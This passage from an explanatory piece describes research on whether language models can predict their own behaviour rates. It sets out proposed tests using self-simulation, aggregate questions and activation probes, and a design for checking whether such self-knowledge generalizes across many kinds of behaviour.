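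Broader training is more promising, though Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it will work better for some behaviors than others. They found gains for behaviors that differed between models, that safety training hadn't taught the models to deny, and that took only a single response. They treat this pattern as a hypothesis because nine evaluations are too few to separate these factors.

They also propose three tests of what limits the models. Researchers could ask a model to write out its answer to each test item before predicting its rate. If its predictions improved a lot, the model could simulate itself but wasn't doing so unprompted. They could also show the model all the items at once and ask for the overall rate. If that worked worse than asking about each item and averaging the answers, the model would be having trouble combining many cases. Finally, they could train a probe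 to predict a model's rates from its activations. If the probe succeeded where the model failed, the information would be present but the model couldn't put it into words.

To show that self-knowledge generalizes, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on records of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of behavior, then remeasure each model's behavior and test its predictions about kinds that none of the models were trained on. They would also need to subtract any improvement that comes from a model becoming more typical. If accuracy on the unfamiliar behaviors kept rising as the training got broader, the models would be learning something more general than a list of rates. The researchers could then change each model's behavior with training that never mentions the model, as Binder and colleagues did, and ask for its rates again. A model that had memorized its rates would repeat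 the old ones, while a model with a general ability to work out its own tendencies should report new rates that fit its changed behavior.
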